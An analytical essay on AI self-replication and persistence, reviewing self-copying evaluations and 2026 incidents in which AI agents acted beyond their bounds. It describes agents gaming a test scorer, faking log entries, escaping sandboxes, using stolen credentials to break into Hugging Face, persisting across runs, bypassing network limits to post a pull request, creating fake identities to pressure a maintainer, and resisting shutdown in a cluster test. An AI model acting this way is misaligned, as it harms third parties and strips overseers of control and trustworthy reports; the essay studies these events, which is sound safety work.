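In controlled tests, researchers usually supply the hardware, so the agent doesn't have to pay for a machine. They often supply the weights and the target as well. In 2024, agents copied files on computers they could already use. By 2026, they were breaking into other machines and installing working models there. In most of these tests, researchers had told the agent to copy itself or another model. Few tests included anyone trying to stop it.

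### Copying files on request

In 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by making working copies of themselves. The phrase comes from international statements on AI safety, many of which list self-replication among the few things AI systems should never do.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes self-replication tests in which an agent with access to a computer's files copies the file that holds its weights and starts a new instance. According to Air and colleagues, an agent using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B managed this in 70% of attempts in the Fudan team's later work, but it had direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in, open an account or pay for anything.

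The agents crossed a red line if that line is simply the ability to make a working copy. But people presumably drew the line because they feared copies that nobody could control, and a copy made at the researchers' request on their own equipment is far from that. A September 2025 paper, mentioned in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, similarly argued that an agent's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy.

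### The steps one at a time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to test everything an agent would need, including the steps the Fudan test left out. AISI's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, covers four abilities: getting the weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the hardware while avoiding human control. It has 20 evaluations, each made up of smaller tasks. AISI's announcement gives the number of tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a caption.

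Several of the tasks are ones an agent would have to do on a shared compute platform. In one, the agent has to open an account with a cloud provider and complete the email and text-message verification. In another, it has to pass a simple identity check. In a third, it has to set up a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same. AISI simulated outside services where it could, so opening an account in the test doesn't show that a model could get past a real company's fraud checks.

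AISI tested seven leading models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a "pass@10" score above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. Pass@10 is a generous measure because it is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a pass@10 of about 52%. An agent can fail to install software nine times and try again, but it may lose an account if it fails nine identity checks in a row.

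The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as choosing a suitable rented server or sending cryptocurrency. Some also persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, and AISI thought this would seriously limit their access to the financial system unless a person helped them. The models also struggled to set up lasting deployments and to get weights past realistic defences.

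AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it there. AISI didn't report scores on identity checks separately, although it had expected them to improve substantially as models got better at generating images.

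AISI still considered the models unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. A model that succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time gets through all four 41% of the time, if the steps are independent. AISI also noted that a model with a perfect score might still be unable to replicate, because the tasks are simplified. Failure is stronger evidence than success, since a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate.

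These scores are now old. None of the blog posts that AISI had listed by late October 2026 has a title announcing newer ones.

### From break-in to working copy

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested several of the steps in sequence. Their agents had to break into another computer, install a model and harness there, and get the model to answer requests. In most runs, both computers were simulated machines on a single GPU server, and the target ran a web application with one deliberate flaw that was easy to exploit. The agent received one prompt at the start and no further help.

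The May 2026 paper covers more than 1,000 runs. These are the results for the first target:

| Agent's model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
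| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

In the most widely quoted result, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, but it was installing Qwen's weights rather than its own. Any attack by the new copy on another machine would have relied on Qwen's abilities, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of its own runs.

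The result for Qwen3.6-27B seems more relevant to a runaway agent because the model copied its own weights and needed just one A100 GPU. But only 48 runs didn't end in a refusal, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

Claude improved almost entirely at the steps that follow the break-in. Opus 4 got into the target in all 36 of its runs, but usually failed to transfer the weights or get the model working. Opus 4.6 nearly always managed both. Transferring weights and getting a model running are ordinary technical work, and an agent would have to do much the same on a server it had rented legitimately.

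A model hub sometimes made this work easier. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the 119 GB of Qwen3.5-122B weights from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it. This would presumably have looked to Hugging Face like any other download of a public model.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of a successful Qwen3.5-122B copy and started new runs from it against a second machine, then did the same for a third. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 9% on the second machine and 6% on the third.

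The researchers then ran a test without saved states or simulated machines. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine, installed its own weights and launched a new agent, until the researchers ended the experiment. This was one successful demonstration, so it doesn't provide a success rate. The researchers had rented all four servers and arranged for each copy to find the next one, so the agent never had to open an account, pay a bill or search the internet for a machine with a suitable GPU.

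### Planted flaws and missing guards

Outside experts were more impressed by how quickly the results had improved than by the hacking itself. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the agents had performed a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Live Science noted that the researchers had told the models to replicate, given them the tools and directed them at deliberately vulnerable systems.

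Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no intrusion detection or other defensive layers, and stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. They argue that their main contribution is to show what an agent can do after a break-in, and that other research shows hacking skills improving separately.

This reply is better than it might seem, because the planted flaws can't explain the rise from 6% to 81% when Opus 4 already got past the same flaws every time. The flaws do make 81% far too high as an estimate for well-defended computers. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade also built a public simulator, which projects how far agents would spread if they did as well against real computers as in the tests. The objection is much more damaging to the simulator, which depends on that assumption.

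The experts also doubted that an agent could move hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network unnoticed. Watkins thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos needed too much hardware to replicate this way at all. Air and colleagues accept that defenders could detect the transfers in principle. But they point out that large transfers are routine on systems used for AI, that their agents moved the weights in several ways, and that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes. They cite a 2024 estimate that the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder.

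A 119 GB transfer should stand out in an ordinary office, but it might not in a cluster where engineers move models around every day, and those clusters are also where an agent would find enough GPUs. The ten-day figure probably overstates how long an agent would go unnoticed, because many human intruders take care to stay quiet. Nobody was watching for the agents in these tests, so the results don't show how long one would last against an alert security team.

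Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. They gave their agents the target's address, so they did not test this step.

### Worms that bring their own model

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a whole network to explore. The agent was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws those attacks exploit stops them. This worm used an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single GPU, to work out a separate approach for each machine.

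Researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They had given every machine a common, realistic weakness. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of copies reached seven generations, and the average was about five.

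The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm had correctly identified.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives success rates for each stage of what appears to be the same study. The agent found about 80% of the weaknesses, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits. Multiplying these rates gives about 37% for a complete attack. The agent had ready-made tools for copying itself, whereas Air and colleagues' agents mostly had to work out that stage for themselves, so the 88% rate is weak evidence of whether a small model could install itself unaided.

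Most machines on such a network can't run a language model. When the worm captured one with a GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the surrounding software, which sent prompts to a captured GPU. In effect, the worm ran its own inference endpoint on stolen hardware, so no commercial provider could refuse its requests or close its account.

Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated small models, which fail largely because they lack technical knowledge that larger models have memorised. Their harness supplied that knowledge when the model needed it. An agent running on an old model file may still be able to use new attacks. The worm read published security notices and exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended.

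But people put a lot of skilled work into this harness, so the experiment is better evidence of what a capable criminal group could build than of what an agent would manage alone. The researchers withheld details of how the worm works. They also contained it carefully and deliberately left out features that would help it hide, so the results can't show how long it would survive on a network whose owners were looking for it.

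In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who both work at Anthropic, asked whether a self-replicating model needs powerful GPUs. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them, much as Petals divides a model among volunteers' computers. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent would need about 21 minutes to write a 500-token action.

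The researchers had set up the TV boxes themselves, so they tested separately whether an agent could do such work. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another test, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, had to spread a model to eight simulated Android devices on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials. The Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) that GLM-5.2 reached seven devices in the fifth trial. It also reports that notes passed from one generation to the next raised the success rate for installing a model from 45% to as much as 84%.

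This last result suggests that an agent's notes can help its copies nearly as much as a better model would, and notes are tiny compared with weights. An ordinary shared text file could therefore help a population of agents improve without retraining.

Saxton points out that the devices had an access port that required no password, which made the test easier in an important way. Zhou and Freeman call their results an upper bound and say that they don't yet have "a full rogue replicator". Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) went further and said that the experiments did not show self-replication, partly because the controlling model ran somewhere else. They seem to be right under a strict definition of self-replication. GLM-5.2 was spreading a model with 8 billion parameters, so the copies would have been much less capable than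 the agent that installed them. The same was true of Claude's copies of Qwen.

Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models kept improving at their past rate, the researchers expected them to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. They thought small models able to spread their own weights might follow soon afterwards, although the number of copies might take days to double. The prediction is based on a past trend and a test without passwords, so it is a better guide to when small models could pass the test than to when they could survive on real devices.

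### Would an agent do it without being told?

Air and colleagues distinguish whether an agent can replicate if it tries (ability) from whether it would try ("propensity"). Their study, RepliBench and the worm experiment all measure only ability. To measure ability, researchers more or less have to tell the agent what to do.

Ability and willingness are hard to separate completely, because an unwilling agent gets a low score. In RepliBench, some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical, or said they had finished when they had done nothing. Air and colleagues therefore left refusals out of their success rates. Counting them would have lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15%.

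The refusals also varied by target. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time with the first target, never with the second, and 78% of the time with the third, so it doesn't seem to have a settled objection to copying itself.

A model could also hide its ability by failing on purpose. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs of this and found no case in which a model reasoned about underperforming. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on the text the models wrote while working, so it could have missed deliberate failures that the text didn't mention.

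*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came closer to testing whether agents are inclined to copy themselves. The researchers told each agent that it was running a service on a computer cluster and had to keep it continuously available. They warned that the service might be scaled down to save resources, but did not mention copying. An automated process then kept shutting down instances of the service.

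Of the 21 model versions tested, 18 started extra instances at least once. This usually didn't help, because the process that was shutting down instances shut down the new ones too. The solution was to set up a separate deployment that the process would leave alone, which only seven versions ever did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of its runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. Qwen2.5-72B started extra instances in 80% of its runs but never moved to a separate deployment. Gemini 2.5 Flash went beyond three instances in 80% of its runs but solved the problem in only 20%. These percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per version. Most of the models were already old when the report appeared in February 2026.

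An engineer with the same instructions as the agents would probably also have started another copy of the service, without any wish to survive, although Liu and colleagues describe the successful runs as an "escape" from a threat to the agent's existence. The copies stayed inside the cluster the agents were managing, and those made by Claude, Gemini and GPT models can't have included the weights, which stay with their developers. This is persistence more than self-exfiltration. It shows that an agent may copy itself because an ordinary task seems to require it, so a company that asks an agent to keep something running at all costs might get unwanted copies.

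An agent that copied itself after being told not to would be more worrying. According to the laboratory's summary of an earlier experiment, in which agents had to keep a busy service responsive, the threat of shutdown could bring back some models' intention to replicate "despite prohibitions". The summary gives no figure for how often this happened.

There is also some evidence of models trying to move their own weights. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, it tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The difference shows that a threat to a model's values can greatly change its behaviour. But the researchers created both the threat and the opportunity, so the percentages don't measure how often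 a model would do this in ordinary work.

When AISI introduced RepliBench, it cited experiments like this one to suggest that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motive, might have kept models from escaping. Its later evidence gives that view less support. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025, even though scores had risen from 5% to 60%. If many models already had the motive and lacked only the skill, one would expect at least a few clumsy attempts.

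Air and colleagues agree that current models may have no lasting motive to replicate, but think this could change as companies train them to pursue goals over longer periods, since an agent that stays running has more chance to finish its work. The tests so far can't show whether they are right. The agent's own inclinations matter much less when someone wants to release a self-copying agent. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, copied itself across three continents because a person had prompted it to.

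## What have AI agents done on real platforms?

In most of the tests above, researchers told an agent to copy itself and supplied the machines. During 2026, agents also used real websites and cloud services without permission and without being told to. They were usually trying to pass a test or finish a task. The largest case by far is the attack on Hugging Face in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

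OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of secret data from the target. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to see the most its models could do.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task and several days to work on it had little left to try except cheating. Most of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

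OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through flaws in the internal service that supplied their software. That evening, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help in the same service, and others found it and replied. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, 2026) reconstructs what happened on the resulting unsanctioned message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

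On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put on the internet without requiring a login. The application gave them a more convenient way to get online than OpenAI's own software service. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board.

The break-in began on Saturday 11 July. An agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return private information, and that afternoon another agent got a server to run its commands. Agents working on other projects quickly switched to the break-in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board joined in, and about 700 agents took part in total. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access to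 several of Hugging Face's clusters. They ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

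Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions over the four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that most failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a cloud command that could have destroyed something, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This is some evidence of caution, though not about entering the systems or taking data from them.

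### How the companies connected it to OpenAI

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not whose they were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model without safeguards as possibilities. It had thousands of records of the agents' actions on its servers, but these didn't show where the model was running. A host that found a real runaway copy might face the same difficulty.

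OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The next day, OpenAI announced that the two companies had been investigating the same attack.

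Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". On 27 June, a security tool had flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software service as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop it.

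On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. Staff then discovered that agents had given themselves administrator access and installed their own programs. OpenAI took the service offline, erased the messages by switching to a fresh copy, and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents had found a new way to leave messages.

OpenAI points out that the research model had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available. A later review of one training run found that serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply. Erasing the board removed the agents' notes but not what the model had learned from using such boards. This probably helps explain how quickly the agents set up another one.

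### A relay app in May

The earliest message on the board dates from 12 May. An agent in training needed a file it could not reach, guessed another agent might have it, and left a note in the software service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own.

On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run, which had access to web pages through a restricted service, found six Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed. They used these to create a private dataset and then a small application on Hugging Face that relayed web requests. The application was working at 20:53 UTC, four minutes after they had set it up. A minute later they used it to search Google for a file they had been unable to download. By 21:08 they had used it to set up a second relay under another user's account.

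An agent set up its own working software on a public hub within minutes. But the software only relayed requests and contained no model, so it couldn't have decided what to do next. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this episode to the July attack. It doesn't say how long the relays stayed online or who removed them.

### What the agents used outside services for

The agents used several outside services in May and July, and each had a fairly distinct purpose.

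| Service | Purpose | Known period of use | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay apps on Hugging Face | Reaching other websites | 26 May | OpenAI doesn't say |
| A Modal customer's open application | Running code and getting online | 9–13 July | Hugging Face contacted Modal to have the agents locked out |
| A user's account at an unnamed storage company | Storing replies, credentials and attack files | 9–13 July | OpenAI saved and removed the public files after its 19 July alert |
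| Public datasets on Hugging Face | Passing instructions, collecting results, storing tools and stolen data | 11–13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |

In all four cases, the agents used accounts or applications that belonged to somebody else. They also controlled the workers they had captured through public datasets. A program on each worker checked a dataset for new instructions every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset, so the agents didn't have to connect to the worker directly. Other agents could read the results even if they had never had access to the worker.

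Wijk and colleagues found that most conversation between agents stayed inside OpenAI, with only a small minority on outside services, including Hugging Face datasets. Public platforms seem to have been much more useful to the agents for operating other people's machines than for talking to one another.

The agents used customers' accounts at two of the hosts without breaking into the hosts' own systems. Modal confirmed that the agents had controlled only its customer's application and had not got past the barriers around it. OpenAI found no sign of harm at the storage company beyond the misuse of one account, whose password somebody had already exposed. To either company, this looked like unusual activity in a customer's account.

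### Inside two public repositories

HiddenLayer found two of the public Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used for storage. Using only public access, it listed 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. The uploads began at 17:01 UTC on 11 July and ended at 01:38 UTC on 12 July. Many of the agents stopped running at about that time, which may be why the uploads ended.

The objects included the agents' programs, command output, and files taken from Hugging Face. They also included working credentials, one of them a database password with no expiry date, which anyone could have copied while the repositories were public. A second attacker could have used these credentials to get into Hugging Face without repeating the agents' work, so poor storage practices made the incident more dangerous than the agents' aims alone would suggest.

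Some of the stolen files were records from an earlier AI agent's security test, including its private strategy notes and feedback on its work. This fits the theory that the agents were looking for help with their own tests. Other tools collected far more than that would require, such as lists of everything in a cloud account and data from stored copies of hard drives. HiddenLayer concluded that no one could tell from the files alone whether this toolkit belonged to an attacker with much broader aims. A host that found such a repository could learn a lot about its owner's capabilities but would have very little evidence of the owner's motives.

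The agents also repeated a lot of their work. They wrote the same sequence of login steps at least three times and ran four similar processes at once on one machine. HiddenLayer wondered whether this came from limited memory, machines that kept resetting, or several agents working in parallel. Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds of agents were involved and did not always coordinate well, so parallel work is probably part of the explanation.

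HiddenLayer saw only about 8% of the attack's duration, and only the activity that passed through these two repositories. It also couldn't read many of the files because the agents had encrypted them. Hugging Face had sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers could still get them after the attack. The agents had not arranged this, but it kept their tools available after they lost access to Hugging Face.

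### No sign of copied weights

None of the published investigations describes an agent copying its weights. In its report, OpenAI details what the agents took and where they put it, and mentions weights only when describing how the company secured them afterwards. OpenAI also discloses a great deal that is embarrassing, so it is less likely to have left out something so important. But it doesn't state outright in the report that no weights left the network.

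The other investigations can't settle this. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, none about weights, and HiddenLayer's encrypted files could in principle contain anything.

The known file sizes also suggest that the files were not model weights. OpenAI mentions that the agents uploaded a 16 MB private archive and downloaded a 731 MB file. Even a small model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per weight. OpenAI says its research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the research model's weights would presumably be far larger.

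Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned "self-migrating command-and-control staged on public services". This refers to the channel through which the agents sent instructions to captured machines. The channel could move from one service to another, while the models stayed where they were.

The agents obtained storage, relays and the ability to run code on other people's computers, but apparently didn't use any of this to store or run a model. They had no obvious need to, because OpenAI was already running them. OpenAI had started the runs and knew about them, so this wasn't quite a rogue deployment in the usual sense, but for most of the time OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing.

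This made the attack much easier to end. The programs on Hugging Face's workers could fetch instructions and carry them out, but the instructions had to come from agents on OpenAI's computers. After many of the agents stopped on 12 July, activity fell sharply, even though Hugging Face did not lock out the others until the next day. The agents had also found little that was useful to them, which may have contributed to the drop. An attack run by copies on rented or stolen GPUs would not have ended when OpenAI's runs did.

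The remaining agents had not planned much for losing access. When their stolen logins stopped working, some told the board. One got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait.

### Work that outlasted a run

The agents were better at passing on their work to one another. The agent that started the main message board was running low on its budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and much more time. The first agent handed over its notes and unfinished projects, and the second went on to coordinate hundreds of other agents, sending about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. OpenAI had launched both agents, so the second was not a copy made by the first, but it continued the same work from a text file.

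Some agents also left programs to find out how the test's automated scorer worked and report back after the agents' own runs had ended. These programs had to outlast the runs because an agent normally stops when it submits its answer, before the scorer checks it. Most attempts to record the scorer failed or produced false alarms. At least one revealed part of the command that started the scorer, and later agents used this in their own attempts.

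The clearest case came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. In a separate test, agents using a different unreleased model found a security key and some code that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software service, and used them to regain administrator access. They could create new credentials whenever they needed them, so they didn't have to keep a program running inside the service.

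This was a clear case of persistence, but it didn't involve copying weights, and the new agents used a different model. Stopping the original model would not have prevented it. The following day, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

But the agents depended on OpenAI to keep launching new runs in an environment where the old files were still available, and on later agents finding those files. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that a project can pass from one run to another than that agents could keep one going by themselves.

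### Were they after the answers or the scorer?

Hugging Face and OpenAI both described the attack as an attempt to steal the test solutions. In the technical timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it believes the agent wanted to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own".

Wijk and colleagues reached the somewhat different conclusion that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of the main board's creation, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

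The belief was mistaken, because OpenAI's set-up didn't include this check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the supposed check, and attacked another company in the process.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' work, and 66 in gaining credentials or infrastructure more generally. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The motives also overlap, because an agent might look for somebody else's solution to learn how the scorer had judged it.

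Both accounts describe cheating, and neither suggests that the agents were trying to escape or survive. The difference between the accounts matters more for explaining why the agents cooperated. A stolen answer would help only an agent with that task, but a way to fool the scorer would help every agent on the board. This gave the agents a reason to share discoveries and build tools for those that arrived later. Twenty-one of the 100 agents also said that helping the others was a reason they joined.

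The agents generally understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from the hijacked Modal application because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). The investigation found that three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

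### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had better access than outside researchers usually get, but it was still limited. They spent six days at OpenAI and covered events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May episode and the 19 July run. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

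The researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much for anyone to read in the time available, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, some of which they didn't notice for a while, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose work it was reading. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

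The records were also not entirely reliable. Agents had learned to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the records contained at least one of these fake entries. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would be harder to notice. The researchers could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to agents in their set, so they probably didn't miss many participants.

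I would trust the counts of agents and messages more than the fine-grained account of motives.

It is also uncertain how well the incident represents the agents that people normally use. OpenAI later tested models on ExploitGym with the instructions and harness it gives to customers, and found that this setup could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and the agents with the best access to a company's weights are often the ones it uses for internal research.

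### A pull request nobody wanted

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a separate case in which an unreleased model left its restricted environment and posted to GitHub. OpenAI described this case a day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The model was working on a public benchmark called the nanoGPT speedrun, where the goal is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the model invented a technique that improved the result. The benchmark's instructions were to publish results as a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code. OpenAI's staff had told the model to post only to Slack, the messaging system the company uses.

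According to Enterprise DNA, the model took less than an hour to find a flaw in the restrictions on its internet access and open the pull request. OpenAI suspended use of the model inside the company, then restored limited access under tighter controls. The software developer Schmalbach notes that earlier models gave up on this step when the restrictions blocked them, while this one could work for much longer and kept trying.

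The agent used GitHub for its normal purpose and apparently stored only its work there. It didn't try to hide what it was doing, since a pull request is public and goes to the project's maintainers. The conflicting instructions make its choice easier to understand, but they don't excuse bypassing a restriction to follow the less authoritative one.

### Fake accounts in a British test

The UK's AISI also had an incident later in July, while testing whether agents could break into simulated networks. It had given the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

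Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and the AI Security Institute knew of no harm to anyone, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

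The agents seem to have used the project to get into the test network, so their motive was again to complete a task. But they were deceiving a real person, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely tried to do. An agent with any other goal could put the same pressure on a host that relies on volunteers to review contributions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions are closer to what a runaway agent would need. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model registered real accounts with outside companies that direct internet traffic to a user's machine, whereas AISI's earlier RepliBench tests had simulated outside services where possible. During the July attack, OpenAI saw no successful attempt to open a Hugging Face account, and the agents relied on other people's accounts.

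The model also used a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent, presumably running on Mythos 5, had left in public. An agent can therefore pick up what another company's agent has left behind, much as OpenAI's agents picked up each other's files on 19 July. In its second action, the model made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held files meant for attacking the test network, but the set-up didn't work, and it disappeared when the test ended.

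AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It had told the agents which networks they could attack and named some systems they could not, but had not explained what they could do with their internet access. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to the activity. An instruction could have made the limits clearer, although the July agents at OpenAI mostly carried on after recognising that they were breaking the rules.

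Other companies reported similar problems during the same weeks. At Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI and others, a mistake left a test that was meant to be isolated connected to the internet. The target's made-up name happened to match a real website, so an OpenAI model attacked that site. This is weak evidence that the model was willing to break rules, because it appears to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases of their models hacking real systems during tests.

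### Mining during training

Researchers affiliated with Alibaba reported that an agent mined cryptocurrency during its training, using GPUs they had provided for other work. The mining had no evident connection with the agent's task.

Unlike the human miners, the agent didn't have to find hardware first. Mining would help an agent support itself only if the agent also controlled the coins and could spend them on a machine elsewhere. Without those steps, the mining was a misuse of the developer's hardware that the developer could end by stopping the training run.

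## What do hosting platforms check for?

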